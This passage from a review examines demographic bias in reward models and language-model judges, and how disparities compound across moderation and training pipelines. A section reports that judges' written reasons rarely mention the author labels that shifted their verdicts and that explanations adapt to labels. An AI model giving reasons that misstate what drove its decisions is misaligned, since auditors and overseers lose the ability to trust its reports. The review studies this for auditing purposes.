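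Their main dataset was StereoSet. Each item has a short context and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one unrelated to the context. The table gives the results for Skywork-8B, one of five highly ranked reward models they studied in detail. The percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds.

| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | Continuation against the stereotype scores higher |
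| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model favours occupational and gender stereotypes but avoids racial and religious ones, and these tendencies cancel out to give a total of 49%, which looks neutral. The total also depends on how many pairs of each type the dataset contains. It would still be 49% with equal numbers of each type, but a dataset made up mostly of gender pairs would make the same model look clearly biased.

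All five leading models favoured gender stereotypes to some degree, and four favoured occupational ones. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, but with only 78 pairs, this was statistically significant for just one. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite of either. Seven favoured racial stereotypes and seven favoured the opposite.

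A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Given a stereotypical continuation and an unrelated sentence, four of the five models scored the stereotypical one higher in 87% to 95% of pairs, which is reasonable because only that sentence follows from the context. But InternLM2-7B, which avoided racial and religious stereotypes most strongly, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs. A developer who used it to choose the best of several replies might get irrelevant ones.

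That result depended heavily on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B scored the unrelated sentence higher in only about 13% of pairs. It also went from avoiding stereotypes overall to mildly favouring them. The gender, racial and occupational results for the other four models did not change direction.

### Two gender tests that disagree

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, and compared the scores that reward models gave the male and female versions of each sentence. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B had no measurable preference, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes more than the other four models did.

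The tests can disagree because they measure different things. A reward model that scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses could have no overall preference on WinoGender, even though it followed the stereotype every time. StereoSet would detect this pattern. A model that always scored "he" higher would do badly on WinoGender but would contradict the stereotype about nurses. A developer who runs only one of these tests can easily miss a bias.

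WinoGender results also change with the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text changed the preferred version in 9% to 32% of pairs, depending on the model. Skywork-8B preferred the male version in 73% of pairs without the instruction and 61% with it.

A model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard is little help in finding a less gender-biased model. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, morality and ethics, 0.56 with avoidance of racial stereotypes, and 0.52 with avoidance of religious stereotypes. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which would mean that higher-scoring models avoid them less, but the result was not quite significant and came from combining DPO models, which clustered near neutral, with dedicated reward models. Among the 13 dedicated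 reward models alone, the correlation was 0.18 and far from significant.

A reward model that performs well on safety overall may still judge discrimination poorly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked how often each of the five models scored a safe reply above an unsafe one. Discrimination was the weakest category for four of them, at 76% to 86% accuracy. The same four were at least 90% accurate on requests for hazardous information.

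Reward models for images have related problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people in an image significantly predict its score, and that the disparities resemble real-world demographic patterns. A developer who uses these models to choose training images would favour some groups without intending to. However, some of the matched images differed in small details, such as earrings or background, which may have affected the scores.

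### Whose opinions score highest

A political or personal question may have no correct answer and no stereotype to avoid. A reward model still scores some answers above others, and those answers may be more common in some demographic groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven reward models on 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with a standard formula (softmax) and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

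The seven models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worse. The models agreed strongly on how to rank income groups (0.91) and age groups (0.80), but weakly on ethnic groups (0.30) and hardly at all on citizenship (0.05). The evidence for a shared bias by ethnicity is therefore much weaker than the average correlation suggests.

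The similar order may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a question has three ordered answers. Group A's answers split 30%, 40% and 30%, and group B's split 60%, 30% and 10%. A reward model that scores all three answers equally would have a match of 0.97 with group A and 0.75 with group B. Reward models that give answers nearly equal scores would therefore best match the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Comparing them with a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the ranking this explains.

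Developers can't count on a description of the user to correct for whose opinions a reward model favours. Elle added the target group to the prompt in three ways, such as a short biography, and compared the models' scores with that group's answers. The effects were small, and most models matched the group's answers better without the added text.

The same seven models shared no pattern of stereotypes. On a set of questions that sometimes lack enough information to answer, one model never gave its highest score to "unknown" while another nearly always did. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so these models are from an older generation than those Yang tested.

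### Academic disciplines as demographic groups

People from different groups ask chatbots different questions. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, point out that matched-pair tests miss any bias that results from this difference. They propose comparing a reward model's average score on material from each group, provided that the material is of equal quality.

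The benchmark used 16,000 arXiv papers, 2,000 from each of eight disciplines. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the reply was the paper's actual abstract. For all eight reward models, average scores differed significantly between disciplines in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs.

With 16,000 texts, even small differences are statistically significant. The reported statistics imply that discipline accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. This effect is real, but it isn't clear that it is an effect on groups of people, because Song and colleagues treat physicists, economists and mathematicians as demographic groups, and the physicists' texts are all about physics. A reward model that gives lower scores to formulas or short abstracts would appear to be biased against mathematicians. Separating group from topic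 would require texts by several groups on the same topics, which this dataset doesn't have.

The benchmark also compares scores across prompts, since every title makes a different prompt, but Bradley–Terry training does not determine the level of scores for each prompt. A reward model could give lower average scores on economics than on physics and still pick the better of two replies equally well in both.

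Song and colleagues' other main finding is that the two models at the top of RewardBench are also the fairest. This finding depends on dividing the largest difference between disciplines by the average score, and that ratio isn't meaningful when the scores' zero point is arbitrary. If the disciplines' averages run from 1 to 2 around a mean of 1.5, the ratio is 67%. Adding 10 to every score changes no comparison between replies but reduces the ratio to 9%. One model in the study had a ratio of −112% because its average score was negative.

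The share of variation explained by discipline doesn't depend on the zero point, and it gives a different result. It is about 3% for ArmoRM, which ranks second on RewardBench, and about 16% for Nemotron-4-340B, which ranks first. These are the lowest and second-highest shares among the eight models. So the benchmark doesn't support the claim that better reward models are fairer, even if disciplines count as groups.

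### Base model or preference data?

To reduce a reward model's bias, a developer needs to know whether the bias came from the base model or the preference pairs. The clearest evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who trained reward models from Llama and Gemma in the same way and measured how quickly the difference inherited from the base models faded.

One study used lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value, agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models built on Gemma did. The same difference was present in the pretrained base models' word probabilities, before any preference training.

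In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over about the first 4,000 training steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Christian and colleagues then varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but the Llama and Gemma models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs made little difference.

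Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team found a large gap between its Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its associations too.

These experiments measured values, not demographics, so they don't show that a base model passes on a bias against a dialect, race or gender, or that 100,000 pairs would remove one. They also used one-word answers and base models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

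An experiment that did measure demographic cues suggests the opposite. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from seven base models on replies from Reddit and an Anthropic dataset of chatbot replies. They then added a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of a reply and checked how the reward model ranked it.

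A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored replies containing "I am a woman" higher than the same replies without it 98.8% of the time, and higher than the same replies with "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two replies lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, from about 79%. People don't normally start legal advice this way, so the test shows how sensitive the model is to the phrase rather than how often users would encounter the problem.

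Much of the effect comes from adding any statement of identity. In the same model, replies with "I am white" beat replies with no added sentence 91% of the time, and replies with "I am black" did so 99% of the time. The preference between groups was smaller but still large, with "I am black" beating "I am white" 79% of the time.

The direction of these preferences depended on the preference data. Models trained on Reddit replies consistently scored "I am a woman" higher than "I am a man", and usually scored "I am black" higher than "I am white". Models trained on Anthropic's data generally scored a reply highest with no added sentence, probably because a chatbot's reply doesn't normally claim a human identity. They also tended to score "I am white" higher than "I am black", though these results were noisier.

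Kumar and colleagues prompted the base models to choose between replies before preference training, and each model showed its own pattern of bias. Flan-T5-Large, for example, favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the same Reddit data, the patterns became similar. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data. However, they measured bias by prompting the models before training and by using a score afterwards, and that change of method could explain some of the apparent convergence.

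The amount of data can't explain why the work on Reddit datasets reached a different conclusion from Christian and colleagues. Each Reddit dataset had on the order of 10,000 pairs, fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. More likely, preference data overrides the base model's associations where the pairs contain a strong signal about a cue, and leaves them in place elsewhere. The training method may also matter, because Christian and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, which could preserve more of the base model.

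Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a reward model's base family predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its RewardBench score did. Within a family, the score did not correlate with stereotype avoidance. But models from one family often share preference data as well as a base, so this finding doesn't show whether the base or the preference data is responsible.

For dialect, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two reward models that Yang tested, both from the research institute Ai2 and based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The one built on the pretrained version scored answers 0.41 points higher when questions were in Standard American English, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 points higher when questions were in African American English. The starting model may therefore matter for dialect too. But there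 are only two models, and their scores come from different prompts, so the comparison can't show whether either would push a chatbot away from African American English.

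## Language models as judges

An operator can change what an LLM judge rewards by rewriting its prompt, whereas training determines what a reward model rewards. The judge can therefore grade almost anything, including essays and job applications, and its associations about groups of people may carry over to each task.

### The prompt, the verdict and the reason

A judge's prompt usually contains the task, a rubric, the text to grade and the required answer format. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used a typical pairwise prompt, which casts the model as an expert evaluator, shows it a question and two answers, and asks for the number of the better answer followed by a brief reason. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10 and print only the number. Small changes in wording can change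 scores a lot. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to be very strict, the average score it gave fell from 8.46 to 5.27.

A language model writes its output from left to right, so if the format puts the verdict before the reason, the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. It might still describe the factors that led to the verdict.

A stated label, such as a name or a line in a profile, can reveal an author's identity to a model judge, and so can the way the text is written. An operator can delete the label but can't easily remove dialect from the text. Labels and dialect need separate tests because a model can describe a group favourably when someone names it and still mark down text written in its dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues found for African American English.

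### Labels that state the author's group

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a label for each author, for example "male" for the first and "female" for the second. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again, with the texts unchanged.

They define two measures. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label. But they calculate the shift rates in their results differently, as the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the first text under one labelling minus the percentage under the other. This gives a net figure, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 12 out of 100 verdicts go to whichever text is labelled "male" and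 10 go to whichever is labelled "female", 22 verdicts have changed but the reported shift is 2 points. The net figure shows which label the judge favours overall, but not how many authors won or lost because of a label.

Gender and ethnicity labels both changed verdicts, but neither did so in a consistent direction across judges and tasks. Gender labels shifted verdicts by up to 6 points towards women and up to 4 points towards men, while ethnicity labels shifted them by up to 3 points towards White authors and up to 8 points towards Black authors.

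Age and education had much larger effects. The judges consistently preferred text by an author labelled "old", and Claude 3 Haiku did so by 29 points on the stories. Also on the stories, the label "educated" shifted preferences toward the author by 8 points with GPT-4o, 65 with Claude 3 Haiku and 74 with Qwen3-235B. A net shift of 74 means that in at least 74 of the 100 pairs, Qwen picked whichever story carried the label "educated". Groups differ in how much schooling they have had, so a judge that sees author profiles could disadvantage a group this way even if race has no effect on its choices.

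The small shifts for gender and ethnicity are weaker evidence of fairness than they look, because 100 pairs are too few to detect a small preference. If a share *f* of the verdicts change and the net shift is small, the standard error of the shift is about √(*f*/100). With 10 changed verdicts, that is 3.2 percentage points, and the test reaches an 80% chance of detecting a true preference only when that preference is about 9 points.

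The largest ethnicity result, 8 points for Llama on the stories, is borderline. In the most extreme case, exactly eight verdicts changed, all in the same direction. The probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, which isn't low enough to be statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons (six judges on two tasks). No single result therefore establishes a racial preference. However, at least four of the six judges leaned towards the label "Black" on the stories, by 3 to 8 points, so a small shared preference is possible.

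A judge that sees the labels "Black" and "White" under two stories may also recognise that it is being tested for fairness, as the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested often did. The labels "educated" and "uneducated" are less obvious signs of such a test, which might explain part of the difference in results.

### Writing that reveals the author's group

Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, tested judges with no label. They used 145 emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a deadline extension, and native speakers' rewrites of them. Six models read each email separately and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on fluency, on status (intelligent, competent, educated) and on solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). For comparison, 1,536 native speakers each rated one email from a slightly larger set.

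All six models gave learners lower ratings on all three scales, and so did the human raters.

| | Fluency | Status | Solidarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | −1.11 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.95 | −0.62 | −0.22 |

GPT-5.4 marked learners down slightly more than people did for intelligence and competence, but less for warmth. Two small open models with 8 billion parameters had the smallest gaps. Better judges may be better at reproducing native speakers' attitudes.

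The models also rated learners differently according to their first language, while the human ratings showed no significant difference. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to fine detail in the text and people respond to the fact that the writer is foreign. But human ratings are noisy, and the smallest *p*-value among the human tests was 0.055, so people may have made similar distinctions that the experiment couldn't detect.

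Language models can penalise style when grading even if the prompt forbids it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in non-native phrasing (such as "2x is becoming 8"), producing 180 altered answers. Two models graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, under instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

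| Average points lost on essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

These penalties were very consistent. Qwen must have taken exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays for non-native phrasing and left the other two scores unchanged, because no other set of whole-number penalties would give the reported average and effect size.

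Mathematics and programming scores barely changed. The only significant penalty was 0.40 points from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. This is plausible, but both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so those scores would barely change even if the models had biased associations. The models' mathematics scores also had no correlation with the human reference scores.

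The researchers wrote both the answers and the errors, so the size of the penalty may be different for real students. They also didn't ask people to grade the rewritten essays. Some rewrites may have been harder to follow, and a human grader with the same instructions might also have marked them down slightly.

### When is a lower mark for style fair?

Whether a penalty is a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Jadhav and colleagues asked for a grade on content alone, so deducting a point for phrasing violates the rubric unless the phrasing obscures the argument. In the Japanese study, a lower fluency rating for learners is probably accurate, but a lower intelligence rating is harder to justify, because writing in a second language is weak evidence of intelligence.

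Agreement with human graders doesn't settle the question. GPT-5.4 came close to the human gap in status, and that gap is itself a prejudice.

The hardest case is a test of English, where grammar and word choice are part of what examiners measure. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned judge based on Google's Gemma 3 27B to score 12,100 TOEFL essays on a 0-to-5 scale, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human examiners had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band, and Gayed compared the judge's scores across first languages within each band.

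The judge gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in every band. The gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The judge moved 48% of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers down to medium, but only 14% of those by German speakers. Among low-band essays, it moved up 52% of those by speakers of the European languages and 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. These differences don't show up in overall agreement with the examiners, which was 79% for Japanese speakers and 77% for German speakers, because scoring a group too low causes errors in the high band but prevents them in the low band.

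The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data doesn't explain the gap. The judge had trained on 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet it scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed avoids calling the gap a bias. Each band covers a range of scores, so the European-language essays in a band may have been better than the East Asian ones in the same band. This is somewhat likely, because the examiners put 43% of the European-language essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian ones.

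The width of the bands alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the examiners' scores for each language follow a normal curve, a rough calculation from the shares in each band implies that the European-language essays in the medium band were about 0.1 points better on average, whereas the judge's gap was 0.33. Errors in the human ratings could account for some of the rest, since a strong writer's essay is more likely to be in a lower band by mistake. Measuring how much of the gap is bias would require the examiners' original scores or a second human rating, and even those would miss any bias that the examiners and the judge share.

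### Bias as a direction in the judge's hidden state

Xu and colleagues looked inside judge models for the source of unfair scores. They took answers to 4,500 benchmark questions and added seven types of irrelevant cues, including claims about other reviewers' opinions, missing citations and a note on the author's identity. Seven judges scored the answers with and without the cues. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B, while favourable cues had little effect.

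The example negative identity note describes the author as a known extremist, and the example positive note describes an LGBTQ+ advocate, so the two are not an ordinary demographic pair. With Llama 3.1 8B, the negative note lowered scores by 0.94 points on average and by about 2 points on two benchmarks about social questions. Human raters shown some of the same answers did not think the note made the answers worse.

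The positive note also lowered scores, by 0.19 points overall and about 0.5 on the two social benchmarks. This could be a bias against LGBTQ+ authors, but Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a neutral note, such as "provided by a teacher". A note saying that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered scores, by 0.46 points, so the drop may come from adding any note about the author or the reviews, whatever it says.

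To find the mechanism, the researchers recorded the judge's hidden state at the last token before the score, with and without each cue. They kept the pairs in which the score had changed by at least 2 points in the expected direction, and used the shifts in hidden state to estimate a direction *v* for each type of cue. The idea is close to the average embedding shift *s* between two dialects, except that Xu and colleagues also intervened on it. During scoring they replaced the hidden state *h* with

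*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets how hard they push. If *v* merely accompanies biased scoring, adding it to a clean answer should do nothing in particular.

Adding the direction for negative author identity to clean answers moved the scores by 2.65 points. The size of this shift depends on α, so it should be compared with the effects of other directions at the same strength. A random direction moved the scores by 0.28 points, and directions taken from other types of cue moved them by 1.04 on average. The other cues' directions should have worked equally well if *v* only encoded "give a low score", and no better than a random one if every cue had a completely separate mechanism. The intermediate result suggests that the mechanism is partly shared across cues and partly specific to each.

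Subtracting a direction also removed 52% to 62% of the distortion in scores caused by three other cues (missing citations, bad reviews and a note that nobody had checked the answer). Asking a language model to rewrite the text neutrally removed 9% to 15%. The reversal experiments did not cover author identity. Xu and colleagues present subtraction as a test of causation, not a debiasing method, and they don't claim that *v* is the only route by which a cue affects the score.

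The same directions can be used to flag scores that a cue may have lowered. A linear classifier that used them predicted which cued answers would lose a point or more, with an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. This method requires access to the judge's activations, so operators can't use it on judges available only through an API. Nobody has shown that it works for dialect or non-native writing, where the cue runs through the whole text instead of appearing in an added note.

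### What a judge's reasons leave out

The results from Marioriyad and colleagues are evidence against relying on the judge's written reasons when an auditor has no access to its activations.

| Judge and task | Label | Net shift in verdicts | Reasons that mention the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Education | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Education | 65 points | 1.5% |
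| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Age | 29 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Ethnicity | 0 points | 25% |

An auditor who searched the judges' reasons for mentions of labels would pass Claude 3 Haiku, which often chose the story by its label, and flag Gemma, whose verdicts had no net shift. The judges also mentioned labels less often for stories (2% on average) than for factual answers (10%), even though labels affected the story verdicts more.

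The Japanese emails show the same problem without any labels. The models rated learners as less competent, but at most 11% of their written comments mentioned competence, focusing on grammar and fluency instead. The comments would look like ordinary language feedback to someone checking for prejudice.

A judge's explanation can change even when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries with labels saying whether a language model or older software had written each one. The labels were true, swapped, replaced with meaningless badges or left out. The researchers measured changes in the explanation separately from changes in the ranking, including cases where the ranking stayed the same, and found that judges often adapted their explanations to the labels.

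Having the judge explain its reasoning before it gives a score doesn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with and without this step. Under the strict prompt, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.35 points when the judge reasoned first and by 0.36 when it gave only a number. Under the milder prompt, they lowered scores more with reasoning (0.86 points) than without (0.75).

A matched-pair test of a model's verdicts doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method that runs such tests on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the decisions that changed and checks whether significantly more changed in one direction than the other. The method then discards any bias that the model mentions in its reasoning, because its purpose is to find hidden biases. A fairness audit should keep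 the stated ones too, since a bias harms applicants whether or not the model mentions it.

A judge's stated reasons may still be useful for deciding what to test. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had judges explain their own mistakes, and a second model picked out possible biases from the explanations. The researchers then edited the wrong answers to include each suspected trigger and checked whether the judge chose them more often. They counted any increase in errors as confirmation, however small, so some of the 14 to 48 biases they found per model are probably noise. An auditor using this method to test demographic cues would need a significance test.

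### Newer judges and other languages

Many of these judges are older models. The six in the label experiment include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the graders in the essay study are about as old. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with four other judges. Gao and colleagues added eleven kinds of cue, including gender and other demographic cues, to good answers to 50 questions. Nearly all the altered answers scored lower than the originals, which they interpret as a sign of robustness.

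Gao and colleagues mainly compared cued answers with clean ones, not one group with another. That makes sense for a fake citation, which should lower an answer's score. It doesn't work for gender, because a judge that deducts points when an answer refers to a woman may deduct just as many when it refers to a man. In that case, the judge may be penalizing irrelevant detail rather than showing gender bias.

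The newest judge in these studies is GPT-5.4, which Orita and colleagues tested in April 2026, so models released later that year aren't covered. The limited evidence suggests that better models may reduce bias from labels more than bias from writing style. The notes that Xu and colleagues added affected GPT-4.1 least and smaller models most. With the Japanese emails, however, the small models had the weakest gaps. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different languages and tasks, but an operator shouldn't assume that upgrading the judge will remove a penalty on non-native writing.

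Outside English, even basic checks on model judges are often missing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that 26 used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, so a bias in that family could affect most of the results. One of the papers used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as the correct answers by default.

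## How disparities add up across a pipeline

Operators rarely rely on a single tool. A chatbot service might run an embedding-based monitor on each message, a guard model on each reply and an LLM judge on stored conversations. The chatbot's developer will already have used data filters and a reward model in training. A small disparity at each stage can grow, shrink or disappear, depending on how the operator combines the tools' decisions and whether the tools make mistakes on the same items.

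### Three checks on one message

Suppose three tools check every message, and each wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless messages and 4% of group B's. If the tools err independently and any flag blocks a message, the service blocks 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of group A's harmless messages and 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, of group B's. The ratio between the groups stays close to two, but the gap widens from 2 percentage points to 5.6.

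If the service blocks a message only when all three tools flag it, the false positive rates multiply and fall to 8 in a million for group A and 64 in a million for group B. The ratio between the groups rises to eight, but the service blocks almost no harmless messages. An auditor with 10,000 harmless messages from each group should expect less than one false positive in either set.

Misses move in the opposite direction. The table adds the miss rates from the earlier invented example, 10% for group A and 30% for group B.

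| Rule for blocking | False positives, A | False positives, B | Misses, A | Misses, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tool | 2% | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| Any of three flags | 5.9% | 11.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| At least two flag | 0.12% | 0.47% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| All three flag | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 27.1% | 65.7% |

An operator who tries to protect group B from false alarms by requiring all three flags also widens the gap in misses from 20 points to 39. If the three tools always err on the same items, the second and third add nothing, and the rates stay at those in the first row under every rule.

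The same arithmetic applies when one tool checks many messages. After 34 harmless messages, a member of group A has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm and a member of group B has a 75% chance. The gap is widest at this point, then narrows as both chances approach 100%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one message to the next, which is doubtful for someone who always writes in the same dialect. In practice, some people would probably get many false alarms and others none.

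### Filtered data, rewards and selection

A data pipeline removes a document if any of its filters flags it. If three independent filters each keep 90% of group A's documents and 80% of group B's, the final corpus retains 73% of group A's documents and 51% of group B's. If group B wrote 10% of the original text and group A wrote the rest, group B's share would fall to 7.2%. If the filters all discarded the same documents, using three would have the same effect as using one.

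A mild dialect preference in annotators' labels can become a strong one in the trained chatbot. If annotators choose the Standard American English version of a reply 60% of the time, a reward model learns to score that version about 0.4 points higher. By the formula from Christian and colleagues, that gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by 1.5 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 5. If the two versions start out equally likely, the trained chatbot uses Standard American English 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the annotators, and 88% of the time when β is 5.

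Filtering and reward can also reinforce each other. The three filters multiply the odds in favour of group A's writing by about 1.4. If a model's output exactly reflected its training text, the reward model's later factor of 7.4 would bring the total to about 10.5. Real models don't reflect their training text that exactly, but the factors would still multiply.

Some developers skip the training and use the reward model to choose the best of several drafts. How much this favours one dialect depends on the size of the dialect gap relative to other differences in score. Suppose each draft is equally likely to be in Standard American English or another dialect, Standard American English scores 0.4 points higher on average, and scores within each dialect are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chosen draft is in Standard American English 56% of the time with two drafts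 and 67% with 16. If dialect were the only source of differences in score, the figure would be 94% with four drafts.

### Fair parts and unfair systems

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that tools that are each fair can form an unfair system. Their main definition of fairness limits how much two people's chances of an outcome can differ, based on how similar the people are for the task. If the limit for two people is 2 percentage points, a tool that flags one of them 2% of the time and the other 4% is fair. If three such tools run in a chain and a flag from any of them counts, the gap grows to 5.6 points, which exceeds the limit.

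They also found that adding another fair tool is safe if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of a positive result and the new tool also gives everyone at least a 50% chance. This could be true for applicants to several colleges that admit most people, but false alarms are too rare to meet the condition.

A system can be unfair even when its classifiers accept each group at the same average rate. In one example, a classifier accepts every member of one group with 75% probability. In a second group, it always accepts half the members and accepts the other half with 50% probability. Both groups have an average acceptance rate of 75%, but after two independent attempts, 93.75% of the first group have been accepted at least once, compared with 87.5% of the second.

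A pipeline can also treat groups unequally because of how its tools' errors overlap. Suppose each of three tools wrongly flags 4% of each group's harmless messages, so each tool passes an audit. If the tools wrongly flag the same messages from group A but err independently on group B's, a service that blocks on any flag will block 4% of group A's harmless messages and 11.5% of group B's. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

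A pipeline adds another complication because later tools receive only what earlier ones let through. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) showed that there is no limit to how unfair even a two-stage pipeline can be, and that naive audits miss systematic unfairness. For example, if a monitor blocks every harmless message with a reclaimed slur, the guard model behind it never receives one. Its logs would contain no false positives of this kind, even if it would block every such message. In that case, replacing the monitor with a fairer one would leave users no better off.

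### Do models make the same mistakes?

Recent measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

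effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Nine judges therefore provide about 2.2 votes' worth of information. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

Better judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three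 Gemini models. The errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open models, at 0.07.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

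These correlations change the earlier arithmetic. If two tools have the same false positive rate *p* and their errors correlate at ρ, they both wrongly flag a harmless message with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With ρ at 0.4, that is 0.8% for group A and 1.7% for group B, compared with 0.04% and 0.16% if the tools were independent. Correlation keeps the ratio between the groups near two instead of four, but it makes joint false alarms 10 to 20 times as common as an operator assuming independence would expect.

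None of these studies compared demographic groups, so they don't show that judges fail the same people. They also used questions with accepted answers, whereas tools in a real pipeline often do different jobs. A small guard model and a leading judge might behave more like the nearly independent pairs that Hossain and colleagues found.

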